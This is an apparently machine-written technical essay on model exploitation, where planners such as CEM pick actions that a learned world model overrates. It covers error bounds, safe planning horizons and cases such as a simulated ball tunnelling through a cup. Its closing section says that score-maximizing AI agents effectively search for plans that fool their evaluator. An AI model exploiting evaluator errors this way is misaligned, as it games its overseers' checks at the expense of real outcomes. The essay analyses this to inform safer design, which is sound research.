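# Whether short planning horizons and replanning are enough to stop strong optimizers exploiting world-model errors

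## How an agent plans in imagination and how it exploits model errors

A world model is a learned model that predicts what state or observation will follow from a given state and action. An agent can use it to try out actions without performing them. The agent feeds a candidate sequence of actions into the model, gets back a predicted sequence of states (an imagined rollout), scores the result and moves on to the next candidate. A planner is the search procedure that runs this loop and returns the best plan it finds. Roboticists like this approach because they can use one model for many tasks by changing how rollouts are scored.

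Learned models contain errors, and a search for the highest score favours actions that the model overrates. Researchers call this model exploitation. The two standard remedies are to plan only a few steps ahead, which limits how much errors accumulate, and to replan after each new observation. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of their own work on real robots, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) found both effective. It is less clear whether they stay effective when the search is very strong.

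### One planning call, step by step

Take a robot arm that must reach a pictured goal. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, built such a system around a Franka arm, a laboratory robot with a two-finger gripper. They give it one photograph of the finished scene, say a cup held above the table, and no pictures of the stages in between. An encoder (a neural network that stays fixed throughout) turns each camera image into a grid of numbers called features. The world model takes the recent features and an action and predicts the features one step later. The planner then looks for the action sequence a that minimizes

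‖ẑ(a) − z_goal‖₁

Here ẑ(a) stands for the predicted features after the last imagined step, z_goal for the features of the photograph, and the bars for the sum of absolute differences. The planning horizon, H, is the number of imagined steps. The score depends only on the last imagined state, and the formula includes no check on whether the cup really left the table.

At each step the arm needs three numbers for the movement of the hand and one for the gripper, so a five-step plan consists of 20 numbers. That is far too many combinations to try exhaustively. Zholus and colleagues use the cross-entropy method (CEM), and one call of it runs like this:

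1. For each of the five steps the planner holds a mean action and a spread around it. It draws 4,096 action sequences from this distribution and shortens any hand movement above a fixed limit.
2. The world model runs every sequence forward, taking its own last prediction as the input to the next.
3. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between its final imagined features and the goal's.
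4. It keeps the 20 best sequences, about one in 200, and discards the rest.
5. It moves the mean most of the way to the average of those 20, adjusts the spread more slowly, and draws another 4,096.
6. After 15 rounds it returns the current mean as the plan.

That makes 61,440 imagined futures and over 300,000 single-step predictions before the arm first moves. Later calls start from the previous plan, shifted forward by the actions already performed, and run only 10 rounds.

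The horizon sets how many numbers the search has to choose and how many times the model runs on its own output. The number of candidates sets how thoroughly each round covers the possibilities, and the number of rounds sets how tightly the search narrows around whatever scored well. These two numbers are a large part of what "optimization pressure" means here, and the horizon does not determine either of them.

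A planner that looks only one step ahead can still search many candidate actions for that step. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the forerunner of RoboJEPA, used a one-step horizon on a real robot arm, with 10 rounds of 800 samples each. The arm therefore chose each action from 8,000 imagined candidates, which took 16 seconds per action. It reached the position shown in a goal image in every trial, and grasped a cup in 60% of trials and a box in 20%. *V-JEPA 2* also capped each movement at about 13 centimetres, because larger actions lie outside most of the model's training data.

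CEM returns a running average of good candidates rather than the single best one, which makes it slightly less prone to exploiting model errors. If the model overrates one isolated sequence, averaging should mostly remove its influence. But if the model overrates many similar sequences, the mean will move towards them and the spread of candidates will shrink around it.

### Acting on the plan

RoboJEPA's arm performs the first two actions of a five-step plan. The cameras then record the new scene and the planner starts again from there, up to ten times in a 20-step episode. This is replanning, also called model predictive control (MPC) or closed-loop planning. The V-JEPA 2 arm replans after every action, while the planner in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) executes its whole optimized sequence before it plans again. In the extreme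 case, called open-loop execution, the agent carries out the entire plan without observing the results along the way.

These designs differ in how many actions the agent takes before it can check the model against a real observation. Even an agent that replans after every action takes one action based only on a prediction before each check.

Much of the evidence about exploitation comes from another use of world models, in which engineers train a policy, a function that maps each state directly to an action, on experience that the model generates. The search then happens during training instead of at the moment of decision, and any model errors it finds become built into the policy's parameters. At deployment the policy reacts to new observations but does not search again. A decision-time planner starts a new search from every real state it reaches, so it may drop a bad plan, but it may also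 find a new error. Results from policy training therefore apply only partly to planners.

### How exploitation differs from ordinary error

Engineers usually measure prediction error by replaying recorded actions through the model and comparing its forecast with what actually followed. Zholus and colleagues do this over nine imagined steps in unfamiliar scenes, and find that the error tracks planning success well on simple reaching tasks. But the recorded actions come from a human operator or an earlier controller, while a planner finds its actions by searching over the model's own scores.

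Suppose a hundred plans would each leave the robot's hand 10 centimetres from the goal, and the model misjudges each distance by up to 3 centimetres, too near as often as too far, so the errors average out to about zero. The planner still picks the plan with the shortest predicted distance, around 7 centimetres, which is about 3 centimetres too short. This is harmless here because the plans are all equally useful, but it becomes harmful when one of them would really knock the cup over and the model happens to overrate that one most.

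An agent may carry out a plan because its model overestimates the plan's value, whereas an underestimate may lead it to miss an opportunity. This asymmetry is the core of model exploitation. Ibarz and colleagues write that the optimization finds places where the model is "erroneously optimistic".

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on recordings of five simulated machines and then planned with CEM. One machine is a cup with a ball on a string, and the task is to swing the ball up and catch it. A common failure was a plan that sent the ball into the cup through its bottom.

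The network had learned that cups are solid. When Lutter and colleagues ran action sequences through the model without any planning, the predicted ball collided with the cup. The model missed the collision only for a sequence found by the search. That search was weak compared with RoboJEPA's, with only 200 candidates and a single round. The planner still found such plans even though it replanned every hundredth of a second. The horizon was 19 steps, so this case does not show what a very short one would have done.

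A second comparison in the same study, between learned models and the true simulator, points to the cause. Lutter and colleagues recorded how much reward their planner predicted with each and how much it got. The planner often predicted too much reward with learned models but rarely with the simulator. For a simulated humanoid, it overestimated the reward at nearly every time step because it had found actions that, in the learned model, left the body floating in mid-air. A model's average accuracy was a poor guide to how well the planner would do. For the ball and cup, only a model with coarse time steps earned a high reward, although its squared error was ten times that of models with finer steps. This makes sense because the model can be inaccurate about where the ball goes after a bounce, so long as it doesn't let the ball pass through the cup.

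### A short history of the term

This problem was observed before it had a name. *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, 1996) describes a simulated cart that must travel to a target without dropping the pole balanced on it. ("Exploiting" in that title means making good use of uncertainty estimates.) Schneider fitted a model to 50 data points and computed the best policy assuming the model was correct. The cart arrived safely from 12 units away but crashed from further out, because the best path under the model strayed far from the data. When the policy took the model's uncertainty into account, the cart started from 17 units away and never dropped the pole.

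Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) brought the problem to the attention of deep-learning researchers in *World Models*. They trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. In early runs the controller found ways of moving that made imagined fireballs vanish as they formed, and Ha and Schmidhuber called such a policy adversarial. With the model's randomness turned nearly off, the controller survived 2,086 time steps in imagination but 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 of a policy acting at random. However, the imagined monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the controller did, so the result shows a broken model more than an exploited one. With more randomness the gap closed, and the best controller lasted 918 steps in imagination and 1,092 in the game.

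*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) contains the most confident statement of the remedy for model exploitation. Their method trains a policy on many short imagined rollouts, each starting from a state the agent really visited. They also train several models and pick one at random for each prediction, so that no single model's mistakes dominate. They write that this combination is "sufficient to prevent model exploitation".

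### What would count as enough

"Sufficient" needs a standard, and the literature contains at least three that are easy to run together.

The loosest standard is good average performance, under which exploitation matters only as far as it lowers the mean. RoboJEPA's largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping episodes, 50% of lifting episodes and 27% of pick-and-place episodes, and the question is whether shorter horizons or more frequent replanning would raise those figures. The ball-and-cup planner easily meets this standard, since its reward was only slightly below what the true simulator allowed, even though it produced tunnelling plans.

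A stricter standard concerns the ranking of plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation in these terms. Write J(π) for the real value of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its value under the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π),

so that reality favours one and the model favours the other. Average accuracy drops out of the definition altogether; only the order matters. Taken literally the standard is hopeless, because the same work proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable once the set of policies is large. A model that swaps two nearly equal plans is hardly dangerous, though. The usable version asks for no confident misranking, meaning that the model never puts a much worse plan ahead by a wide margin. The formal counterpart is a tolerance ε, which also yields a horizon within which the guarantee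 holds.

The strictest standard is that the agent makes no irreversible mistakes, even rare ones. Schneider, who had industrial production lines in mind, argued that physical systems often have states that a controller must avoid even while it is learning. Replanning helps only if a good plan still exists from the state the last action led to. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) cites a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person along and causing an injury that no later observation could undo. The paper classifies the case as model exploitation, but from its description the case looks closer to ordinary prediction error, since nothing indicates that a search had singled out the mistake.

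Success rates are very little help in judging this last standard. Zholus and colleagues ran 30 episodes for each model and task, which is a lot of work on a physical robot. But even if all 30 were free of accidents, the true accident rate could still be nearly one in ten.

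## What a short horizon guarantees

The mathematical case for short horizons holds however hard the planner searches. It rests on the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. If the model's one-step error is bounded, the lemma bounds the gap between a plan's value under the model and its real value. This bound grows steeply with the horizon, so a planner that looks five steps ahead has a much stronger guarantee than one that looks fifty ahead.

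### Why value errors grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and the agent knows the reward for every state and action, so only the predictions of the next state can be wrong. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, across all states and actions, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities). If δ is 0.01, the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at any step.

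Take a plan of H steps. The first reward is safe, because it depends only on the present state and the first action. The model then predicts the second state, and with probability at most δ it gets that state wrong. From a wrong state all H − 1 remaining rewards may be wrong too, so this slip costs at most δ(H − 1). A slip at the next prediction can spoil H − 2 rewards, and so on down to the last prediction, where only one reward is at stake. The total is

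δ[(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1] = δH(H − 1)/2.

That comes to 10δ for a five-step plan and 1,225δ for a fifty-step plan. The possible error is more than a hundred times as large for a plan ten times as long, because the longer plan contains more predictions and an early mistake affects more of the later steps.

Most of the theory discounts later rewards instead of cutting the plan off. The total reward then cannot exceed the effective horizon, h = 1/(1−γ). The standard proof, which Lobel and Parr (2024) set out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, runs as follows when the agent knows the rewards:

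1. A state's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the states that may follow.
2. Subtract the model's value from the real one. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves γ times the gap between two averages.
3. Part of that gap arises because the model averages over the wrong next states. Values lie between 0 and h, so misplacing δ of the probability shifts the average by at most δh.
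4. The rest arises because the model also misjudges what the next states are worth, by at most D, the largest value error at any state.
5. Together these give D ≤ γδh + γD, and solving for D gives D ≤ γδh².

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, h is 10 and the value error is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. With the same δ and γ = 0.99, h is 100 and the error is at most 99 out of a possible 100, so the bound guarantees very little.

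Part of that looseness comes from the proof. It charges for a fresh δ of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the share on which model and reality still agree, which is at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps, and obtain

|V − V̂| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

This bound is 0.83 for h = 10 and about 50 for h = 100. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed an example that reaches it exactly. In their example, the agent in reality stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, while in the model it moves, with probability δ at each step, to a state with no reward. The error still grows roughly as the square of the horizon while hδ is small, and it levels off only once the model mispredicts most of what happens. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms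 for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement has to come from training models differently.

A planner may overrate the plan it picks and underrate the best plan, so its loss can be at most twice the value error. This limit covers every policy at once. As long as δ really is the largest one-step error, the limit is the same whether the planner tries 800 candidates or 800 billion. This is the best argument for using short horizons when the concern is powerful search.

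### Less data calls for a shorter horizon

The lemma takes the model's error as given. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, asked how far ahead an agent should plan when it has estimated its model from limited data. They kept the horizon on which the agent is judged, h_true, separate from the horizon h it uses for planning. If the agent has seen n outcomes of every action in every state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − p

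loss ≤ (h_true − h) + 2h² √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/p) / 2n ).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon h under some transition model. The difference h_true − h accounts for the loss from planning over a shorter horizon than the true one. The rest accounts for the loss from planning with an imperfect model, which grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data. The best horizon is therefore intermediate, and gets longer as n grows.

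This result goes beyond the simulation lemma because it includes the count |Π|. At an effective horizon of 1, |Π| is 1 (barring ties), because the best policy is to take the highest immediate reward whatever the model predicts. |Π| never falls as the horizon lengthens, and in a problem with 10 states and 2 actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Jiang and colleagues treat this as overfitting, because a planner with a longer horizon chooses from more policies and so has more chances to find one that happens to suit the noise in its data. This is essentially model exploitation, and shortening the horizon works against it by reducing the number of policies the planner can choose from.

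They tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with h_true = 100 and models estimated from 5 to 50 short random trajectories. The best planning discount averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps, and rose with the amount of data, as the formula predicts.

Another experiment varied the depth of a tree search on RockSample, a benchmark problem. The best depth increased as the planner simulated more trajectories per decision, from 5,000 up to 100,000. The planner had an accurate simulator, so the extra trajectories simply gave it better estimates. The result doesn't show that stronger search makes longer horizons safer when a learned model is wrong, because more search doesn't correct the model's errors.

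The formula also assumes n observations of every action in every state, so the model is unlikely to be drastically worse for some states and actions than for others. Recordings from a real robot cover states and actions much less evenly.

### What short rollouts achieved in practice

Short rollouts became popular mainly through the 2019 work of Janner and colleagues on model-based policy optimization (MBPO), the method that trains a policy on short imagined rollouts from real states. Their theory bounds how far the policy's real return can fall below the return that the rollouts suggest. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

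γ^(k+1) ε_π h² + γ^k ε_π h + k ε_m h,

where k is the length of the rollouts, ε_π measures how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's average one-step error under the new policy. Longer rollouts add model error through k ε_m h. They also reduce the other two terms, which arise because the rollouts start from states that an older policy visited.

At first, this theory recommended not using the model at all, rather than using it for short rollouts. Janner and colleagues' first bound used only the model's error on the old policy's data and assumed the worst case as the policy changed, which made the best rollout length k = 0. They then measured how the error grows as the policy moves away from the data, and found that it grows more slowly when the model has more data. The bound favored a positive k only after they replaced the worst-case assumption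 with the measured rate.

Their experiments gave clearer support for short rollouts. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but fixing them at a single step kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were fairly accurate but led to worse policies. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

Janner and colleagues also tested for exploitation directly by running a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real environment (itself a simulator). The returns were highly correlated, and the researchers concluded that a policy "may not exploit the model at all" if the rollouts are short enough. In their other tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate them.

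This is real evidence, but it comes from favourable conditions. MBPO keeps retraining its models on data from the current policy, so if the policy drifts towards an action that the models overrate, it soon takes that action in the real environment, and retraining corrects the models' error. MBPO also draws each prediction from one of seven models. A planner that searches a single model, fixed after training, has neither protection.

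Later work showed that a short horizon cannot make up for a model whose single-step predictions are bad. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found that MBPO with one-step rollouts matched the original MBPO on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard benchmark. On the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar tasks and the same physics engine, it failed to improve on a random policy in six of fifteen tasks. Their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), traced the failures to models that underestimated rewards and made unreliable next-state predictions, so the policies were not exploiting overrated actions. In the failing hopper tasks, the one-step error was larger than the quantity the model was predicting. A repaired version beat the model-free baseline on five of seven tasks where MBPO had failed. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement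 Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) went back to long rollouts, on the grounds that short ones rely on learned value estimates, which can also be too optimistic.

Measured errors also grow more slowly than the square of the horizon. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the return that several planners predicted for their executed plans with the return they received. The planners overestimated their return by 2.05 to 2.19 with a 10-step horizon and by 2.41 to 2.56 with a 30-step horizon. Tripling the horizon therefore increased the overestimate by about a fifth, though the comparison is rough because the 10-step figures pool more models. Most of the overestimate was already present at 10 steps, and the paper attributes it to a learned value, optimistic by design, at the end of each rollout.

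The theory gives an upper bound, and the real gap is usually far below it in ordinary cases. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a related bound, for deterministic worlds with worst-case errors, in 525 configurations. The bound held in all of them, and at the median it was about 65 times larger than the real gap. But in the closest configurations, the real gap reached 99.9% of the bound. Relying on the typical slack is therefore risky, because strong optimizers search for exceptional cases.

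### A horizon that rules out confident misranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the simulation lemma to rankings. It first proves that some reversed rankings are unavoidable once the set of policies is rich enough.

The proof has a simple geometric core. Picture each policy as a point, with nearby points for policies whose action probabilities differ slightly. From any point, real value rises fastest in one direction and the model's value rises fastest in some direction of its own. If the two directions differ, there is a small step that raises real value while lowering the model's. A step forward and a step back then give two policies that model and reality rank in opposite order. The only escape is for the directions to agree throughout the region. But value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and functions of this kind are rigid enough that agreement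 in one small region forces the same ranking everywhere. So a model that gets any ranking wrong also gets one wrong in every region, however small, including among nearly optimal policies. (The proof sets aside models under which all policies are equally good.)

The size of the reversal matters in practice, and the model's error, δ, does not determine it. In a three-state example where the highest return any policy could achieve was 10, one wrong model with δ = 0.14 ranked a whole family of policies correctly. Another with δ = 0.81 reversed a pair of policies by 0.66, while one with a smaller error, δ = 0.64, reversed a pair by 4.35.

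With a tolerance ε, a model counts as exploitable only if reality prefers one of two policies by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Suppose such a pair exists. The model's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. If the tight simulation lemma limits every value error to ε or less, no such pair can exist. Setting the lemma's limit equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the safe horizon:

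H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

If the effective horizon is at most H, no pair of policies is confidently misranked. With ε = 1, a tolerance of one step's maximum reward, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Largest one-step error δ | Safe horizon, ε = 1 | Safe horizon, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 10.6 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 |

Planning twice as far requires a model with roughly a quarter of the error. These are effective horizons, in which rewards count for gradually less the later they come. Lobel and Parr also give a version of their bound for plans with a hard cut-off. With ε = 1, the same argument applied to that version allows 14, 5 and 2 steps at δ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 respectively.

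The bottom row allows two steps even with a completely wrong model, but only because its tolerance is so loose. At an effective horizon of 2, the known immediate reward accounts for up to 1, and all later rewards together account for up to 1 more. A tolerance of 1 therefore lets the model be wrong about everything after the immediate reward without breaking the guarantee.

Rare disasters make the safe horizon much shorter. The formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and if the range is wider, the tolerance grows in proportion. Suppose an accident has a reward of −1,000 and ordinary steps have rewards between 0 and 1. To keep the tolerance at one ordinary reward, ε has to fall to about 0.001, which at δ = 0.01 cuts the safe horizon from 11 to about 1.1. A model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability anywhere therefore supports almost no planning ahead under the strictest standard, which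 doesn't allow even one irreversible mistake.

The guarantee also applies to value at the shortened horizon. If a task runs for a hundred steps and the planner uses an effective horizon of four, the theorem rules out confident mistakes about the four-step value. A plan with the best four-step value may still be poor over a hundred steps. Jiang and colleagues capture this loss with h_true − h.

### Which error the theorem measures

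The δ in the theorem is the largest error over all states and actions. Training a model reduces its average error on recorded data, which can be much smaller. Suppose a model covers 10,000 combinations of state and action, predicts 9,999 of them perfectly and gets one completely wrong. Its average error is 0.0001, but its largest error is 1. With ε = 1, using the average error in the formula gives a safe horizon of 101 steps, when the correct value is 2.

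The model's average error on the data would be a good enough measure if the agent behaved like whatever produced the data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* shows that, for a fixed policy, the gap between the policy's value in the model and its real value is the expected discounted sum of the one-step errors along the agent's real path. An error the agent never meets therefore adds nothing to the gap. *Memphis* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a simulated test for AI agents, which its developers built from situations that one AI model had reached in a real attempt. Each simulator error counts in proportion to how often the tested agent runs into it, so the same simulator can be accurate for one agent but not another. The paper warns that agents from another model family may depend more on details that the developers had to fill in.

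A planner chooses actions by their predicted scores, so it may mostly choose actions whose scores are wrong, even if such errors were rare in the data. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that supervised learning typically controls the error on data from the previous policy, and their bounds include a term, ε_π, to account for the change in policy. But that term stays small only if the policy changes slowly, and nothing in a basic decision-time search keeps the chosen actions close to the data.

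Testing a world model on a sample of recorded steps can give a good estimate of its average error, but cannot easily establish its largest error. For that, an engineer would have to check every state and action, or assume something about how the model behaves between the ones checked.

Total variation is also a poor measure of error for robots, because it measures how much two predictions overlap and ignores how close they are. If a model predicts that the hand will stop at 30.0 centimetres and it stops at 30.1, the two do not overlap and the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the hand had gone through the wall. So δ is 1 for any imperfect deterministic model of continuous motion, and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε. In any case, the theorem's proof covers only finite sets of states and actions.

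Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a better measure for this setting. They use the distance between predicted and real outcomes. Let Δ be the largest such distance after one step, and let K be the most by which one step can multiply a gap between two states (the smaller of the model's figure and reality's). After n steps the error is at most

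Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

After five steps, the error is at most 5Δ if K is 1 and at most 31Δ if K is 2. If K is below 1, the error never exceeds Δ/(1 − K), however long the rollout. This suggests that short horizons help most where small differences grow quickly, such as when objects make contact. A ball that just clears the rim of a cup and one that just clips it end up in very different places. These bounds all depend on Δ, though, which is another worst-case figure that training does not control.

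Theorists and roboticists also count steps differently. In the theorem, the reward depends on the current state and action. At an effective horizon of 1, the planner takes the action with the highest known reward without using the model, so model errors cannot affect its choice. The one-step planner in *V-JEPA 2*, by contrast, scores the predicted next image, so its score depends entirely on the model.

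*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives a bound that fits such planners. When the agent simulates H steps and then scores the outcome between 0 and 1, the error in the score is at most

min{1, Hδ} + ε_eval,

where ε_eval is the error of the scoring itself. This grows in proportion to H and not to its square, because only the final state counts. At H = 1 it equals δ + ε_eval instead of zero. The planner is certain to choose the best candidate only if that candidate's real score leads the others by more than twice the error. With δ = 1 no lead is large enough, so the theory leaves a strong search free to find a harmful error within a single imagined step.

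## Why one imagined step can be enough

A planner that looks only one step ahead still compares actions by what a learned model predicts for them, and the model's worst prediction may be much worse than its average one. The argument that a strong search will find such a prediction and act on it has four premises:

1. The planner's score for an action depends on a learned prediction of what the action leads to.
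2. That prediction is wrong for at least one action the agent could take.
3. At least one of these errors lifts the score of a harmful action above the scores of all the good ones.
4. The search is strong enough to find that action.

If all four premises hold, the agent performs the harmful action, whatever its planning horizon. A longer horizon makes the second and third premises more likely to hold, because errors accumulate and there are more plans to get wrong, but both can still hold with a horizon of one step.

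A little algebra shows which errors matter. Let f(a) be the score that action a would really earn, let f̂(a) be the score under the model, and let e(a) = f̂(a) − f(a) be the amount by which the model overrates it. A full search returns the action b with the highest f̂. If a* is the action that is really best, then f̂(b) is at least f̂(a*), and rearranging gives

f(a*) − f(b) ≤ e(b) − e(a*).

The left side is what the agent loses by choosing b. The loss can be large only if the model overrates b, underrates a*, or both. Errors on other actions can change which action the planner picks, but the loss cannot exceed the difference between the model's errors on b and a*.

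Most objections to the argument deny one of the premises:

| Objection | What it denies |
|---|---|
| The agent already knows what each action is worth one step ahead | The score depends on a learned prediction |
| There are few actions, or the model is smooth enough to test thoroughly | The prediction is wrong for an available action |
| The errors lie in inputs that no action can produce | The prediction is wrong for an available action |
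| The errors are too small to change the order, or mostly make actions look worse | An error lifts a harmful action to the top |
| The search tries few candidates, or averages over many | The search finds the error |

The first row covers the simulation lemma at an effective horizon of 1, where the agent doesn't need the model. Replanning isn't in the table because it doesn't make any of the premises false. The agent still sees the real result only after it has acted.

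### A thousand actions and one bad prediction

Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 actions with real scores between 0 and 1. The best action scores 0.9. One action breaks the equipment and scores 0, but the model predicts a 1 for it. The model predicts the other 999 scores exactly.

The model's average error is only 0.001, and engineers who test it on 100 different actions picked at random have a 90% chance of missing the mistake. But a planner that scores all 1,000 actions picks the bad one every time. Scoring that many takes little computation. The one-step planner in *V-JEPA 2* scores 8,000 candidates before each arm movement. A planner that tried only 100 random actions would come across the bad one a tenth of the time and would otherwise do reasonably well.

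A model that underrates every action by 0.3 has an average error 300 times as large as the previous model's, yet the planner always picks the best action, because the error doesn't change how the actions rank. So average error can make a model look better or worse for planning than it is.

The size of the overestimate matters too. If the model had predicted 0.85 for the bad action, the planner would not have chosen it. But if the best action had really scored only 0.3, any prediction above 0.3 would have made the planner choose the bad one. An agent is therefore most vulnerable when it has no good options, because a smaller error can then make it choose a worse one.

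The example is artificial because its error is a single isolated point, which CEM's averaging might well miss. Neural networks usually give similar predictions for similar actions, so a real model is more likely to overrate a whole region of actions.

### Accurate models that lead to bad decisions

A model that passes the usual tests can still contain an error that matters this much. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) built such a model on purpose in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They began with a neural network that predicts the motion of a cartpole, a cart with a pole balanced on it. A CEM planner using this network earned a reward of 176, compared with about 180 for expert runs.

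They then altered only the network's last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters. An optimization algorithm searched for changes to that layer that lowered the planner's reward, with a large penalty for worse predictions on held-out data. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the score on the held-out data rose slightly. The planner's control signals looked much the same as before except around the 25th time step, where a small change in the network's parameters made a large difference to the outcome.

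The experiment shows that a model can match a good one on the standard test and still reduce the agent's reward by nearly half. It doesn't show that a planner would find such an error by searching, or that ordinary training produces one, because the researchers created the error by attacking the model. Their planner also scored sequences of actions, not single actions. Lambert and colleagues conclude that only some of the networks that predict well also control well, and they expect that altering every layer would have revealed even worse cases.

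They also looked at unmodified models, 1,000 for the cartpole and 2,400 for a simulated running robot called the half cheetah. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data from the whole range of states and actions. A later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also reports that predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions chosen.

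One response is to make the model most accurate where a good agent would go. Lambert and colleagues did this by weighting training data near an expert's path more heavily, and the planner learned the cartpole task from less data. But its performance dropped when the data lay too close to that path, because the planner strays from the path when it runs and the model had learned little about what happens there. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance.

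An accidental case comes from *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), which tested world models released by other groups. One was for a task called Wall, in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The training data for Wall contain a mistake. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves one. The model learned both rates, and it predicts only half the true change in position for each action. Its validation loss looked normal, presumably because the validation data contain the same mistake.

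CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Tian and colleagues executed the planner's current plan after every round of the search, to see whether an earlier round had already solved the problem. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that at least one round had solved. In all 61 of these failures where they could compare the final plan with an earlier plan that worked, the model gave the final plan the better score. After they fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, this failure rate fell from 52% to 5%, and the overall success rate of the final plans rose from 39% to 82%.

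Each plan covered five predictions, so this isn't a one-step test either. But the underlying error is present in every prediction and doesn't need a long rollout to develop. Unlike the single bad action in the example above, it covers a huge range of actions, and the usual measure of accuracy still missed it.

### Optimizing when there is no time dimension

The planning horizon doesn't matter when a learned model scores a finished object. For example, Tian and colleagues started with a mosaic of coloured blocks and adjusted it until an image classifier gave a probability of 0.99 that it showed a tabby cat, even though it still looked like a mosaic. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and researchers have found them for many classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs.

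Engineers face the same problem when they use a learned model to design a protein, a molecule or a material. They start with a fixed set of past designs and their measured performance, train a model to predict performance from the design, and then search for the design with the highest prediction. They choose it from a single prediction, with no rollout and no later step at which to replan, and find out if it is bad when they test it in the laboratory.

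The third premise is especially plausible in design problems, where the goal is to find something better than any design in the data. The search therefore has to go where the model has the least evidence. A very high prediction there could mean a breakthrough or an overrated design, and engineers can't tell which from the model alone. They can train the model conservatively by running the search during training and lowering the model's scores for the designs the search finds. This reduces the risk of choosing an overrated design, but it may also hide a real breakthrough.

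The comparison between design problems and robot control is also weakened by the number of variables the search can adjust to exploit a flaw in the model. A protein or an image involves hundreds or thousands of separate choices, whereas a robot arm's action may be only four numbers.

Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, found a similar weakness within a single imagined step. They took states far from the goal, set the action to zero and adjusted the numbers describing each state to bring the predicted next state closer to the goal. A tiny adjustment was enough to make the world model predict that the agent would reach the goal in one step by doing nothing.

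That is about as large as a one-step error can get, but an ordinary planner can't exploit it, because Psenka and colleagues changed the state and a planner can change only the action. They report that the model responds more reasonably to changes in the action, and their own planner avoids the problem by ignoring how predictions change with the state. Their experiment shows that a single prediction can be very wrong, but not that any available action would trigger the error.

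Short horizons do have an advantage here. A one-step planner gives the model a state encoded from a real observation, so the search controls only the action. In a longer plan, the input state from the second step on is the model's own previous prediction, which depends on the actions the search chose. The search might therefore steer the model into one of these sensitive states, which it can't do with a one-step plan.

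### Whether to build agents that maximize a score

Some AI alignment researchers extend this reasoning to any agent that aims to find whatever plan an evaluator rates most highly. They argue that such an agent is in effect searching for plans that fool the evaluator. A better evaluator makes these plans rarer but doesn't change what the agent is searching for. Choosing a simple goal doesn't help either, because a plan can fool an evaluator that counts flowers, not just one that judges human happiness.

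Their alternative is to stop making the evaluation the agent's aim. People often compare a few plans and pick the one that seems best, but they want a good outcome rather than a high rating. Someone who knows that they always underestimate how long building work takes will allow for it, and won't search for the project with the most over-optimistic schedule. An agent that wanted the outcome itself would have the same reason to avoid exploiting errors in its own evaluations. A planner like CEM only maximizes the score, so if it finds an overrated action, nothing else in the system prevents it from choosing that action.

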